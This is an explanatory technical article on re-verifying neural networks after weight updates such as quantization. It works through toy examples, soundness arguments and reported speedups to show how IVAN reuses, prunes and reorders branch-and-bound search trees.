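# Reusing branch-and-bound search trees to re-verify neural networks after weight updates

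## How branch and bound verifies a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Most verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, use branch and bound. They divide the problem into cases, then keep dividing the hard ones until they can settle every case. The cases form a tree, which may take more than a minute to build for a single image if the property is hard to verify.

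Developers often change a network after verifying it. They may round the weights to fewer bits to make the network faster (quantization), delete weights that matter little (pruning), train a bit longer on new data (fine-tuning), or repair a known fault. The proof covered only the old weights, so it no longer applies after any of these changes, and an ordinary verifier has to start over. Incremental verification aims to shorten the new search by using the old one.

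### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is negative, the network becomes a single linear function, which is easy to analyze. Checking every combination of signs is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each additional ReLU.

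A property consists of an input region and a condition on the output. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) expresses the condition as CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the vector of network outputs and C is a fixed vector of coefficients. This means that the weighted sum of the outputs, with coefficients C, must be at least zero everywhere in the region.

The standard example is local robustness. For an image that the network correctly classifies as a 7, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. The network is locally robust there if it classifies all of them as 7. In the inequality that rules out a switch from 7 to 1, C has +1 in the position of the score for 7, −1 in the position of the score for 1, and zeros elsewhere. With ten digits there are nine such inequalities, and all must hold. *Branch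 and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to fold any combination of such inequalities joined by "and" and "or" into extra layers at the end of the network, so that the network outputs a single number. The property is true if the minimum of that number over the region is positive.

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region on which the network violates the condition. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the ReLU has a kink at zero.

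### Why the analyzer is imprecise

Every branch-and-bound verifier uses an analyzer, a procedure that computes a guaranteed lower bound on CᵀY. If the bound is zero or more, the property holds. If the bound is negative, the property may be false, or the bound may be too loose to prove it.

The analyzer first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input to each ReLU. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which propagates the bounds of the input region through the network one layer at a time. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so the analyzer can represent it exactly. A ReLU with l < 0 < u can do either, depending on the input, and Ugare and colleagues call it ambiguous.

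No linear constraint can follow the bend of an ambiguous ReLU. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, therefore enclosed it in a triangle. With c for the ReLU's input and d for its output, the enclosure consists of three inequalities:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The lower two edges of the triangle follow the ReLU itself, and the third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Every input-output pair that the ReLU can produce lies inside the triangle, so a bound computed over the triangle also holds for the real network. But the triangle also contains pairs that the ReLU can't produce. At c = 0 the true output is 0, while the relaxation allows any output up to −ul/(u − l), which is 2 when the range runs from −4 to 4. Wider ranges make bigger triangles, and the imprecision in one layer's relaxation widens the ranges computed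 for the next layer.

The effect appears in a network small enough to work through by hand, a toy example from Bunel and colleagues with one sign changed. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, the two ReLUs compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. The property to verify is y ≥ −5, or y + 5 ≥ 0 in the form above. It holds because y never falls below −4.

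The analyzer cannot see this. Both ReLU inputs range from −4 to 4, so the third inequality gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Together these give a + b ≤ x₁ + 4, which is at most 6, and the best available bound is y ≥ −6. The relaxation reaches −6 at the input (2, 0), for instance, where it permits a = b = 3. The real network computes a = b = 2 there and outputs −4. Such a point is a spurious counterexample: the relaxation violates the property at that input and the network does not. (With the original sign, b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), the two errors happen to cancel, and the relaxation yields the exact minimum of −4.)

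### The branch-and-bound loop

The verifier recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem into subproblems. It keeps a list of unsolved subproblems, which starts with only the original property, and repeats the following steps.

1. **Bound.** Run the analyzer on a subproblem.
2. **Accept.** If the lower bound is zero or more, this subproblem is proved; remove it from the list.
3. **Refute.** If the bound is negative, take the input at which the relaxation fell below zero and run the real network on it. If the network violates the condition too, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
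4. **Split.** If the counterexample was spurious, divide the subproblem into two smaller ones and put both on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds on the whole region.

There are two common ways to split. In ReLU splitting the verifier picks an ambiguous ReLU and assumes c ≥ 0 in one subproblem and c < 0 in the other. Within each the chosen ReLU is linear, so its triangle disappears. On the toy network the run goes like this:

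| Subproblem | Lower bound on y | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| whole region | −6 | splits on a |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 | −4 | accepts |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −6 | splits on b |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ < 0 | −4 | accepts |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | −4 | accepts |

The analyzer proves the property in five calls. It is normal for a split to help one side more than the other. Here, the split on a settles one side immediately but doesn't improve the bound on the other, because b still has its full triangle relaxation.

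Input splitting halves the range of one input instead of splitting a ReLU. This narrows the range of every neuron, so all the triangles shrink a little and some ReLUs stop being ambiguous. In the toy example, halving x₁ gives a bound of about −2.7 on the lower half, which is enough, and about −5.3 on the upper half, which is not. Halving x₂ within the upper half then gives exactly −5 on both sides, which is just enough, so verification again finishes after five calls.

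The choice between input splitting and ReLU splitting depends mostly on the number of inputs. Input splitting works with any activation function, including smooth ones such as the sigmoid, but an image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing. Ugare and colleagues therefore use ReLU splitting for image classifiers and input splitting for ACAS-XU, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

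In both cases the run produces a binary tree, the search tree, which Ugare and colleagues call a specification tree. The root is the original property, every split adds two children, and each edge is labeled with the assumption that the split introduced. A subproblem at the end of a branch is a leaf. In a successful proof, the analyzer has proved every leaf but could not prove any internal node. In Ugare and colleagues' example, a network with four ReLUs, the analyzer computes a bound of −7 at the root. The proof takes four splits and nine analyzer calls, and ends with five proved leaves.

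When the verifier finds a counterexample, it stops at once and may leave parts of the tree unexamined. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a tree with four leaves. Two contain no counterexample, the third contains one, and the verifier did not examine the fourth.

### Why the search can explode

ReLU splitting always ends because each split removes one triangle and the network has finitely many ReLUs. Once every ReLU on a branch has a fixed sign, a linear program decides that branch exactly, as Ehlers describes, so the verifier is complete. But a network with |R| ReLUs has 2^|R| combinations of signs, and in the worst case the verifier would have to call the analyzer on each. One of the networks in the experiments of Ugare and colleagues, a modest classifier of handwritten digits, has 512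 ReLUs and therefore more than 10^154 combinations. A cleverer encoding is unlikely to remove the problem altogether, since Bunel and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-hard problem that is fast in every case.

Actual trees are far smaller. On a hard property of a quantized version of that digit classifier, the from-scratch verifier built a 345-node tree in 75.54 seconds. Trees stay small because small input regions leave many ReLUs unambiguous from the start, and the analyzer can often prove a subproblem long before the branch has fixed every ReLU's sign. How soon it can do so depends heavily on which ReLUs the verifier splits first.

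Suppose the toy network had a third ReLU that read a separate input and had no influence on y. If the verifier split on it first, both children would have the same loose bound as the root, and each would need its own copy of the five-node tree. The run would take eleven analyzer calls instead of five. A useless split near the root doubles the work beneath it, and each additional one in a row doubles that work again.

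The branching heuristic is the rule that picks the next split. It scores every candidate ReLU, and the verifier splits on the one with the highest score. According to Ugare and colleagues, Ehlers's verifier chose ReLUs at random. Later verifiers estimate how much each split would help, using gradients or quick approximations of the bounds. Finding the best split would take too much computation, so the scores are only estimates and are sometimes poor. The verifier can measure how much a split helped only after making it and bounding both children.

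The running time is therefore roughly the number of nodes times the time per analyzer call, since in practice the heuristic takes much less time than the analyzer. *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that when the analyzer is a linear program, each call needs lower and upper bounds for the neurons under the subproblem's assumptions. Some newer verifiers reduce the time per node by bounding many branches at once on graphics processors, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes. Reusing an old tree aims to reduce the number of nodes that the analyzer has to visit.

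### The incremental problem

Re-verification starts with a network that a verifier has already examined and a stored record of that run. An update then changes the network's weights or biases but not its architecture, and the same property applies to both versions. The goal is to determine whether the updated network satisfies the property as reliably as a complete verifier would from scratch, but in less time. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the stored result a template and describes the approach as an emerging one, separate from work on speeding up verification from scratch.

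A search tree built for one network can be reused for an updated one because its edges refer to neurons. An assumption such as "the input of the third ReLU is at least zero" makes sense for any weights, as long as the architecture has a third ReLU. The numbers attached to the tree, such as the lower bound at each node, hold only for the old weights. An ordinary verifier starts from a tree with a single node, whereas the incremental verifier defined by Ugare and colleagues takes two further inputs, a starting tree and a branching heuristic, both derived from the run on the old network.

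The word "incremental" has another use in this field. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) speed up a series of related queries about one network whose weights stay the same. Their verifier reuses conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU signs that an earlier query showed to be impossible. The equations behind a conflict stay the same while the weights are fixed, but a weight update changes them.

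The same obstacle hinders a more obvious approach, which is to use a general-purpose solver in incremental mode. Such modes have long existed in SAT solvers, which look for assignments that make a logical formula true, and in SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which add arithmetic to the logic. While solving one problem, these solvers derive lemmas, which are consequences of the constraints, and keep them for the next. This works well when the next problem adds or drops a few constraints, because the solver can identify which lemmas still have their premises. Ugare and colleagues observe that modern SMT solvers' incremental modes handle only such additions and deletions.

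A weight update changes the constraints that define neurons' inputs. For example, c = x₁ + x₂ might become c = 0.99x₁ + 1.02x₂, and quantization can make such changes to every neuron in the network at once. Yang and colleagues describe the change as quantitative and not qualitative, meaning that it may alter every constraint but the total size of the changes is small. A lemma derived from the old equations may still be true, but its proof no longer applies. Incremental program verification techniques are a poor fit for a similar reason. A program edit usually changes a small part of the code and leaves the rest of the old proof valid, while most network updates alter weights in one or many layers.

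A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver minimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. MILP can encode a ReLU exactly with a variable δ that is 1 when the ReLU passes its input through and 0 when it blocks it. Commercial MILP solvers accept a warm start, in which the user supplies a good solution from a similar problem so that the solver can skip branches that cannot improve on it. Ugare and colleagues tried this with Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, and reported an "insignificant speedup".

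They do not explain the result, and Gurobi's code is not public, but the structure of the problem suggests a reason. A known solution helps a minimizer because it sets a value that the remaining branches have to beat. In verification that value is zero from the start, since the only question is whether the output can go below zero. Bunel and colleagues simplify their own algorithm in this way. When the property is true, every solution the user could supply lies above zero, so it rules out no further branches. The solver spends its time raising the lower bound on every branch, and an old solution does not help with that.

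The tools that reuse an old run each build the reuse into a neural network verifier. DeepInc, which Yang and colleagues presented in February 2023, extends an SMT-based verifier. It checks whether the reasons for closing each old branch, recorded in the solver's internal state, still hold under the new weights. IVAN, which Ugare and colleagues published in June 2023 at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, trims the old search tree, starts the new search from what remains, and adjusts the branching heuristic according to which splits helped last time. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, introduced Olive in April 2025. Olive uses the old tree to decide which subproblems to examine first, so that searches that end in a counterexample reach it sooner.

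## Starting the new search from the old tree's leaves

The simplest way to reuse a search tree is to keep all of it. Ugare and colleagues call this technique "reuse", and IVAN builds on it. The final tree from the original network becomes the starting tree for the updated network, and the branching heuristic stays the same. The list of unsolved subproblems starts with the old leaves instead of the whole property. The verifier then follows the usual branch-and-bound loop, running the analyzer on each leaf with the updated network's weights and splitting a leaf only if the analyzer cannot settle it.

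Starting from the old tree's leaves saves time because the verifier doesn't run the analyzer on the old internal nodes. The analyzer failed at every one of these nodes on the original network, which is why the verifier split them, and it will probably fail at most of them again after a small update.

The toy network from the previous section shows the effect. It computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b, with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is y ≥ −5. Suppose an update changes the input of a to 0.99x₁ + 1.02x₂. From scratch, the analyzer gets a bound of about −6 at the root and about −6 again after the split on a, so the verifier needs the same five calls as before. With reuse it needs three, one for each leaf:

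| Old leaf | Bound on y, original network | Bound on y, updated network |
|---|---|---|
| input of a < 0 | −4 | −4 |
| input of a ≥ 0, input of b < 0 | −4 | −4.02 |
| input of a ≥ 0, input of b ≥ 0 | −4 | −4.02 |

All three bounds are above −5, so the updated network has the property.

### Why the result is sound

The analyzer can use a tree built for the old network to prove a condition about the new one, because the leaves still cover every input in the region. When the updated network runs on an input, the ReLU that the root splits on receives a number that is either negative or not, so the input belongs to exactly one of the root's two children. The same happens at each later split until the input reaches exactly one leaf. If the analyzer proves the condition at every leaf, it has therefore proved it for every input in the region.

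Ugare and colleagues state this as a lemma: the property holds if and only if the subproblem at every leaf holds. They prove it by induction on the number of splits. A tree with no splits has one leaf, whose subproblem is the property itself. For the inductive step, they assume the lemma is true for every tree with i splits and split a leaf of such a tree on a ReLU with input c. One new leaf adds the assumption c ≥ 0 and the other adds c < 0. Together they cover the same inputs as the old leaf, so proving both is equivalent to proving the old one. The lemma is therefore also true for trees with i + 1 splits.

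This argument does not use the weights. The weights determine which inputs belong to which leaf, however, so an update can move inputs from one leaf to another. In the toy network, the point (2, −1.95) used to give a's ReLU an input of 0.05, which put the point in the leaf where both ReLU inputs are nonnegative. After the update, the same ReLU receives −0.009, so the point now belongs to the leaf where a's input is negative. The argument still holds because every input still lands in some leaf and the analyzer checks every leaf again.

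The old tree therefore affects only where the verifier splits. The verifier uses none of the old lower bounds, and its answer would be just as sound if the old splits had been chosen at random, though verification would probably be slow. Even if the old run stopped at a counterexample and left some leaves unexamined, the leaves still cover the region, so the verifier can start from them in the same way.

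Soundness requires the updated network to have the same architecture, or the labels on the tree's edges would refer to ReLUs that no longer exist. The tree must also contain both children of every split, and the analyzer must compute valid bounds for the new weights, as in any verification run.

The same reasoning underlies work on checkable proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) shows how to turn a verifier's run into a tree that another program can check. The tree is valid if each leaf contains a proof that no counterexample satisfies the assumptions on its branch. Many trees may prove the same property. After an update, an old tree lacks only the proofs at its leaves, so the analyzer has to supply new ones.

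Sometimes an update leaves a leaf with no inputs. For example, a new bias might make a ReLU's input positive throughout the region, so that no input reaches the leaf that assumes it is negative. If the analyzer is a linear program, it may find that the leaf's constraints have no solution. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that there is then no counterexample under the leaf's assumptions. The verifier can close the leaf, but it has used an analyzer call on a split that a fresh run would not have made.

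*Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) uses a similar starting point for controllers that solve a long series of closely related optimization problems. It describes branch and bound as covering a set with smaller sets, and allows the search to start from several roots at once. The old tree's leaves form such a cover. The controller's search also starts with lower bounds derived from earlier solutions, whereas IVAN recomputes all its bounds.

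IVAN has good reason to do so. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that a solver can adapt the old tree's bounds to the new problem when only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change. If the coefficients that multiply the variables change, the solver can keep the tree's structure, but the old bounds may be wrong and it has to solve the linear relaxation again. A network's weights are coefficients, so after a weight update the verifier can reuse only the tree's structure.

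### Termination and completeness

Like a run from scratch, a reuse run always ends because no branch can contain more splits than there are ReLUs. This limit holds whether the splits come from the old run or the new one.

The verifier also returns the right answer. If the property holds, the condition holds at every leaf, so the verifier cannot find a real counterexample and, since the run must end, it ends in a proof. If the property is false, some leaf contains an input that violates it. A sound analyzer cannot prove that leaf, so the verifier keeps splitting until it finds a counterexample, at the latest when every ReLU on the branch has a fixed sign.

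This argument applies to ReLU splitting. A verifier can halve an input range forever, so input splitting has a slightly weaker guarantee, which Ugare and colleagues call δ-completeness. Roughly, the verifier may return an input that comes within a small margin δ of violating the property without violating it. Reusing the tree does not weaken this guarantee, because a verifier that starts from scratch has the same one.

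A poor starting tree can therefore cost time, but it cannot produce a false proof.

### How many analyzer calls reuse saves

In the four-ReLU example from Ugare and colleagues, both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output plus 14 is never negative. Verifying the original network took nine analyzer calls and four splits. The update changes the weights and therefore the bound at every node, but verifying the updated network from scratch still builds the same tree, with the same number of calls and splits. If the verifier starts from the old tree's five leaves instead, it proves the property on all of them with five calls and no splits.

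Ugare and colleagues generalize this count into a formula for the running time. Let N₀ be the number of nodes in the starting tree and N the number in the final tree. Each split turns one leaf into two, so a tree with k leaves has k − 1 internal nodes and 2k − 1 nodes in total. The starting tree therefore has (N₀ + 1)/2 leaves. The verifier calls the analyzer once on each of these, and once on each of the N − N₀ nodes that it adds later:

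calls = (N₀ + 1)/2 + (N − N₀) = N + (1 − N₀)/2

In a successful proof, every call ends in one of two ways: the analyzer proves the node, or the verifier splits it. The proved nodes are the leaves of the final tree, so if that tree has L leaves, the number of splits is calls − L. With t_A for the time of one analyzer call and t_H for the time the heuristic takes to choose one split, the total is:

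time = t_A × calls + t_H × (calls − L)

This is the paper's Theorem 1 with its terms reordered. In the example, N is 9 and L is 5. A search from scratch starts with N₀ = 1 and needs nine calls and four splits. A search that reuses the old tree starts with N₀ = 9 and needs five calls and no splits.

The formula assumes that every analyzer call takes the same time across all subproblems and all networks with the same architecture. Ugare and colleagues make this assumption because finding the starting tree and heuristic that minimize the total time is intractable. The number of possible starting trees is exponential in the number of ReLUs. They also treat t_H as negligible next to t_A and ignore the time spent preparing the starting tree. The running time is then proportional to the number of calls.

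Suppose a fresh run on the updated network would make all the old splits and then s more. If the old tree has k leaves, the fresh run takes 2(k + s) − 1 calls and the reuse run takes k + 2s. Reuse therefore saves k − 1 calls, one for each old internal node, regardless of s. With 100 old leaves and no new splits, reuse takes 100 calls instead of 199. With 100 new splits, it takes 300 instead of 399, and the speedup falls from 1.99 to 1.33.

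The best case is s = 0, where the speedup is (2k − 1)/k, or 2 − 1/k. This is 1.8 for the five-leaf example and about 1.99 for a tree with 345 nodes, and it is always less than 2. Almost half of the nodes in a binary tree are internal, so skipping them can save almost half of the calls, but the verifier still has to check every leaf.

Ugare and colleagues' Theorem 6 gives the same ratio, the number of nodes divided by the number of leaves. It guarantees this speedup when the heuristic is unchanged and the update changes only the last layer, by a sufficiently small amount. They describe this speedup as the most that reuse can achieve.

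There is no comparable limit on how many extra calls reuse can add. Suppose an update to the toy network scales down the output weights, so that y = −0.8a − 0.8b. The analyzer's bound at the root is now −4.8, which proves the property in one call. A reuse run starts at the three old leaves and needs three calls. With a 173-leaf tree, it would need 173. An inherited split saves one call if the new proof needs that split; otherwise, the verifier has to prove two subproblems instead of one.

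### Measured speedups from reuse alone

Ugare and colleagues tested reuse by itself on five image classifiers, two for handwritten digits from MNIST and three for small color photographs from CIFAR10. They quantized each network in two ways, rounding its weights to 16-bit integers (int16) or more coarsely to 8-bit integers (int8), and verified local robustness. Each speedup below is the baseline's total time divided by the total time with reuse, over all properties the baseline solved within the time limit.

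| Network | int16 | int8 |
|---|---|---|
| FCN-MNIST (fully connected, 512 neurons) | 2.51 | 1.07 |
| CONV-MNIST (convolutional, 9,508 neurons) | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| CONV-CIFAR (convolutional, 4,852 neurons) | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| CONV-CIFAR-WIDE (convolutional, 6,244 neurons) | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP (convolutional, 6,756 neurons) | 1.64 | 1.15 |

Most of these gains are modest. The geometric mean speedup is about 1.58 for int16 and only 1.05 for int8, so reuse saves little time with the coarser rounding. With reuse, the verifier also solved three properties on which the baseline timed out, two on CONV-MNIST with int8 and one on CONV-CIFAR-WIDE with int16. The speedups exclude these because the baseline has no finishing time to compare.

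The 2.51 for FCN-MNIST is above the theorem's ceiling of 2. Ugare and colleagues do not comment on this. It does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that both runs end with the same tree and that all analyzer calls take equally long, but real runs need not satisfy either assumption.

A fresh run on the quantized network may well build a different tree from the original run, because the heuristic's scores depend on the weights, and some of the new splits may be worse. If the old tree has 9 nodes and its 5 leaves all still verify, but a fresh run builds a tree with 21 nodes, reuse takes 5 calls instead of 21 and is more than four times faster. Reuse is then faster both because it skips the internal nodes and because the old tree happens to have better splits.

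Unequal call times could have the same effect. An internal node has fewer fixed ReLUs than the leaves below it, so its linear program includes more triangles and may take longer to solve. In a large tree, about half of the nodes are internal. If the tree were the same in both runs, a speedup of 2.51 would require calls on internal nodes to take about 1.5 times as long, on average, as calls on leaves. That seems possible, but Ugare and colleagues do not report individual call times.

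A single property may also account for much of the 2.51 speedup, because the speedup is a ratio of total times and slow properties affect it most. The baseline took about 179 seconds on all the int16 properties of FCN-MNIST that it solved, including 75.54 seconds on the property with the 345-node tree. A speedup of 2.51 reduces the total to about 71 seconds. If reuse at most halved the time for every other property, this one must have run almost four times faster. Without call counts or tree sizes for reuse alone, we can't tell which explanation is right, and I don't expect other networks to show the same gain.

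Reuse made verification of the int8 version of CONV-CIFAR-WIDE a third slower. Ugare and colleagues do not explain the slowdown, but the likely cause is old splits that no longer suit the new weights. When a leaf fails, the heuristic can add splits below it but cannot undo the ones above. The final tree is therefore always at least as large as the old one, even when a much smaller tree would have proved the property. IVAN's full algorithm prunes the old tree before the new search starts to address this.

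## Pruning the old tree and reordering its splits

Plain reuse keeps every split in the old tree, including the ones that never helped. IVAN's full algorithm first evaluates how well each split worked in the old run. It then removes poor splits from the starting tree (pruning) and changes the branching heuristic to favor the splits that worked well (reordering). Both steps assume that splits that worked well or poorly on the original network will do the same on the updated one.

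### Scoring the old splits

To measure how much each old split helped, IVAN uses the lower bound at every node of the old tree as well as the splits. Ugare and colleagues define the improvement from splitting node n on ReLU r as

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n))

Here LB is the analyzer's lower bound on the original network, and n₁ and n₂ are the two children of n. Taking the smaller gain makes sense because the verifier has to prove both children, and if one is as hard as its parent, most of the work remains.

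On the toy network from the earlier sections, the bound on y at the root is −6. Splitting on a gives bounds of −4 on one side and −6 on the other. The improvement is the smaller of the two gains, 2 and 0, so it is 0. Splitting the −6 side on b then raises the bound to −4 on both sides, an improvement of 2.

The verifier may split the same ReLU at several nodes on different branches. The observed effectiveness of a ReLU, H_obs(r), is its average improvement over all of them:

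H_obs(r) = (sum of I(n, r) over the nodes in Q) / |Q|

where Q is the set of nodes that the verifier split on r. A ReLU with an improvement of 0.3 at one node and 0.1 at another has an H_obs of 0.2.

This is a rough measure, as the toy network shows. Its two ReLUs, a and b, are interchangeable because flipping the sign of x₂ swaps them. Yet a scores 0 and b scores 2, only because the verifier split on a first. The split on a also let the analyzer prove half of the input region immediately, but H_obs doesn't reflect this because it takes the minimum over the two sides.

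### Changing the branching heuristic

IVAN combines the observed score with the original heuristic's score H(n, r):

H_Δ(n, r) = α · H(n, r) + (1 − α) · (H_obs(r) − θ)

The verifier then splits on the ReLU with the highest H_Δ. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the original heuristic. At α = 1 the verifier ignores the old run, and at α = 0 it uses only the old run. A ReLU gets a bonus if its average improvement was above θ, the threshold for a useful split, and a penalty if it was below.

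Suppose that α is 0.25 and θ is 0.01, and that the verifier has to choose among three ReLUs with these invented scores:

| ReLU | H | H_obs | H_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| q | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| s | 0.35 | none | 0.088 |

The original heuristic would pick p. In the old run, however, splits on p barely helped and splits on q helped a lot, so H_Δ ranks q first and p last.

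The old run never split on s, so s has no observed score. Ugare and colleagues do not say how IVAN treats such ReLUs, and the table is based on the assumption that they get neither a bonus nor a penalty. IVAN must treat them differently from ReLUs it has tried, because subtracting θ from every score would leave the order unchanged. So θ can affect the choice only when the verifier compares a ReLU it has tried with one it has not.

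Reordering also works by itself. The verifier starts from the original property, as in an ordinary run, but uses H_Δ in place of H. This can produce a tree smaller than the old one, which plain reuse cannot do. In the four-ReLU example from the previous section, the original heuristic ranks r₁ first, but the split on r₁ helped little, so the new ranking is r₄, r₃, r₂, r₁. With this ranking, the verifier proves the property on the updated network with two splits and five analyzer calls, building a five-node tree. Plain reuse also took five calls, but those were for the leaves of a nine-node tree.

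### Removing bad splits from the tree

Combining both savings would be best, but they conflict. If the verifier starts from the complete old tree, all the old splits are in place before H_Δ can influence them. If it starts from scratch, it has to call the analyzer on the internal nodes again. IVAN also cannot build the reordered tree in advance, because it can only learn the tree's shape by making the splits and bounding the resulting subproblems.

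IVAN's compromise is to start from a pruned copy of the old tree. The pruning algorithm works down from the root. At each old node n, which the verifier split on some ReLU r, it does one of two things:

1. If I(n, r) is at least θ, it copies the split and continues with both children.
2. If I(n, r) is below θ, it skips the split. It picks the child whose lower bound is closer to n's, copies that child's split in place of the split on r, and continues with that child's own children. It drops the other child and everything below it.

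The closer child is the better choice because its bound is less than θ above n's. The split barely changed the problem on that side, so the splits the verifier needed below that child are probably the ones it would have needed below n. The other child may be much easier to verify than n, in which case its subtree would contain too few splits.

Pruning works well on the earlier variant of the toy network, in which the verifier first splits on a third, irrelevant ReLU and ends up with two copies of the same subtree. That split has an improvement of 0, so with any positive θ IVAN skips it and keeps only one copy, which has three leaves. On the updated network from the previous section, the analyzer proves all three leaves, so verification takes three calls instead of the six that plain reuse would take.

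In the four-ReLU example, the bad split is on r₁ at the root. The root's two subtrees have three and five nodes. IVAN keeps the five-node subtree and attaches it at the root. The pruned tree has three leaves, and the analyzer proves each one on the updated network without further splits.

Pruning can also increase the number of analyzer calls. On the original toy network, the split on a has an improvement of 0, so IVAN removes it and splits the root on b, which gives a tree with two leaves. On the updated network, the analyzer proves the leaf where b's input is negative, with a bound of −4.02. On the other leaf it gets only −5.98, below the required −5, because a has its full triangle again. The verifier then has to split on a and bound two more subproblems. It makes four calls in total, one more than with plain reuse.

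| Example | From scratch | Plain reuse | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Toy network, useless ReLU split first | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Four-ReLU network | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The pruned tree is still a valid search tree. Every split in it has both children, and no branch splits the same ReLU twice, so the leaves cover the whole input region and the earlier soundness argument still applies. The old bounds affect only which splits IVAN keeps.

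Plain reuse is certain to succeed without new splits after a small enough change to the last layer, but pruning removes this guarantee. A pruned leaf covers more inputs than the old leaf it came from, because it no longer assumes a sign for the skipped ReLU, so the analyzer may fail on it even if the weights have not changed. Ugare and colleagues prove their bounds on the size of the update for plain reuse only and leave the full algorithm to future work.

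When the pseudocode skips a bad split, it copies the next split down without testing it, so if a branch consists entirely of bad splits, every second one survives. The pseudocode also omits the case in which the chosen child is a leaf and has no split to copy. The natural solution is to make n a leaf. In a completed proof, this case arises only if n's old bound was between −θ and 0, so the analyzer had only just failed to prove n and might succeed after an update.

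### Speedups on quantized image classifiers

Ugare and colleagues tested reordering alone and the full algorithm on the same five classifiers they used to test plain reuse. Their quantization replaces each weight with s · q, where q is a 16-bit or 8-bit integer and s is a scale factor. The speedups below are again ratios of total times. The last two columns give the number of properties on which only the incremental verifier finished in time.

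| Network | Quantization | Reorder only | Full IVAN | Extra solved, reorder | Extra solved, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-MNIST | int16 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 0 | 0 |
| FCN-MNIST | int8 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0 | 0 |
| CONV-MNIST | int16 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 0 | 2 |
| CONV-MNIST | int8 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 3 | 4 |
| CONV-CIFAR | int16 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 2 | 2 |
| CONV-CIFAR | int8 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| CONV-CIFAR-WIDE | int16 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0 | 2 |
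| CONV-CIFAR-WIDE | int8 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1 | 2 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP | int16 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 0 | 0 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP | int8 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

Full IVAN beat the baseline in all ten cases, with speedups from 1.25x to 4.43x. It was also faster than either technique alone in every case except CONV-CIFAR-WIDE with int8, where reordering alone did slightly better. Plain reuse was slower than verification from scratch on that network, so the old tree probably still slowed verification after pruning.

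Reordering beat plain reuse everywhere except on CONV-CIFAR-DEEP with int8, where the two were almost equal. (The paper's text gives FCN-MNIST with int8 as the exception, but its table shows reordering well ahead there.) The advantage is clearest with int8, the coarser rounding, where the geometric mean speedup is 1.44 for reordering and 1.05 for plain reuse. With int16, the speedups are about 2.0 and 1.58. Reordering probably does better because the new search inherits no splits from the old tree, only a preference that the original heuristic's score for the new weights can outweigh.

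The full algorithm's speedup is about 2.9 for int16 and 1.64 for int8, with a mean of 2.18 over all ten cases. This mean equals the product of the means for reuse (1.29) and reordering (1.69), but the speedups do not multiply this way for individual networks, so the match does not show that the two techniques save separate work. For FCN-MNIST with int16, the product would be 6.8, but the measured speedup is 4.43. For CONV-CIFAR with int16, the product would be 1.6, but the measured speedup is 2.52.

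IVAN never timed out on a property that the baseline could verify, and it solved 13 that the baseline could not. Some of these finished near the time limit. On CONV-MNIST with int16, where the limit was 100 seconds, IVAN needed 90.6 and 95.8 seconds for its two extra properties.

### Most of the savings come from a few hard properties

The largest speedup on a single property was 43. It came from the hard int16 property on FCN-MNIST discussed earlier, which IVAN verified in 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54. According to Ugare and colleagues, pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28, of which 14 were leaves. (A binary tree with 14 leaves has 27 nodes, so one of these counts must be off by one.)

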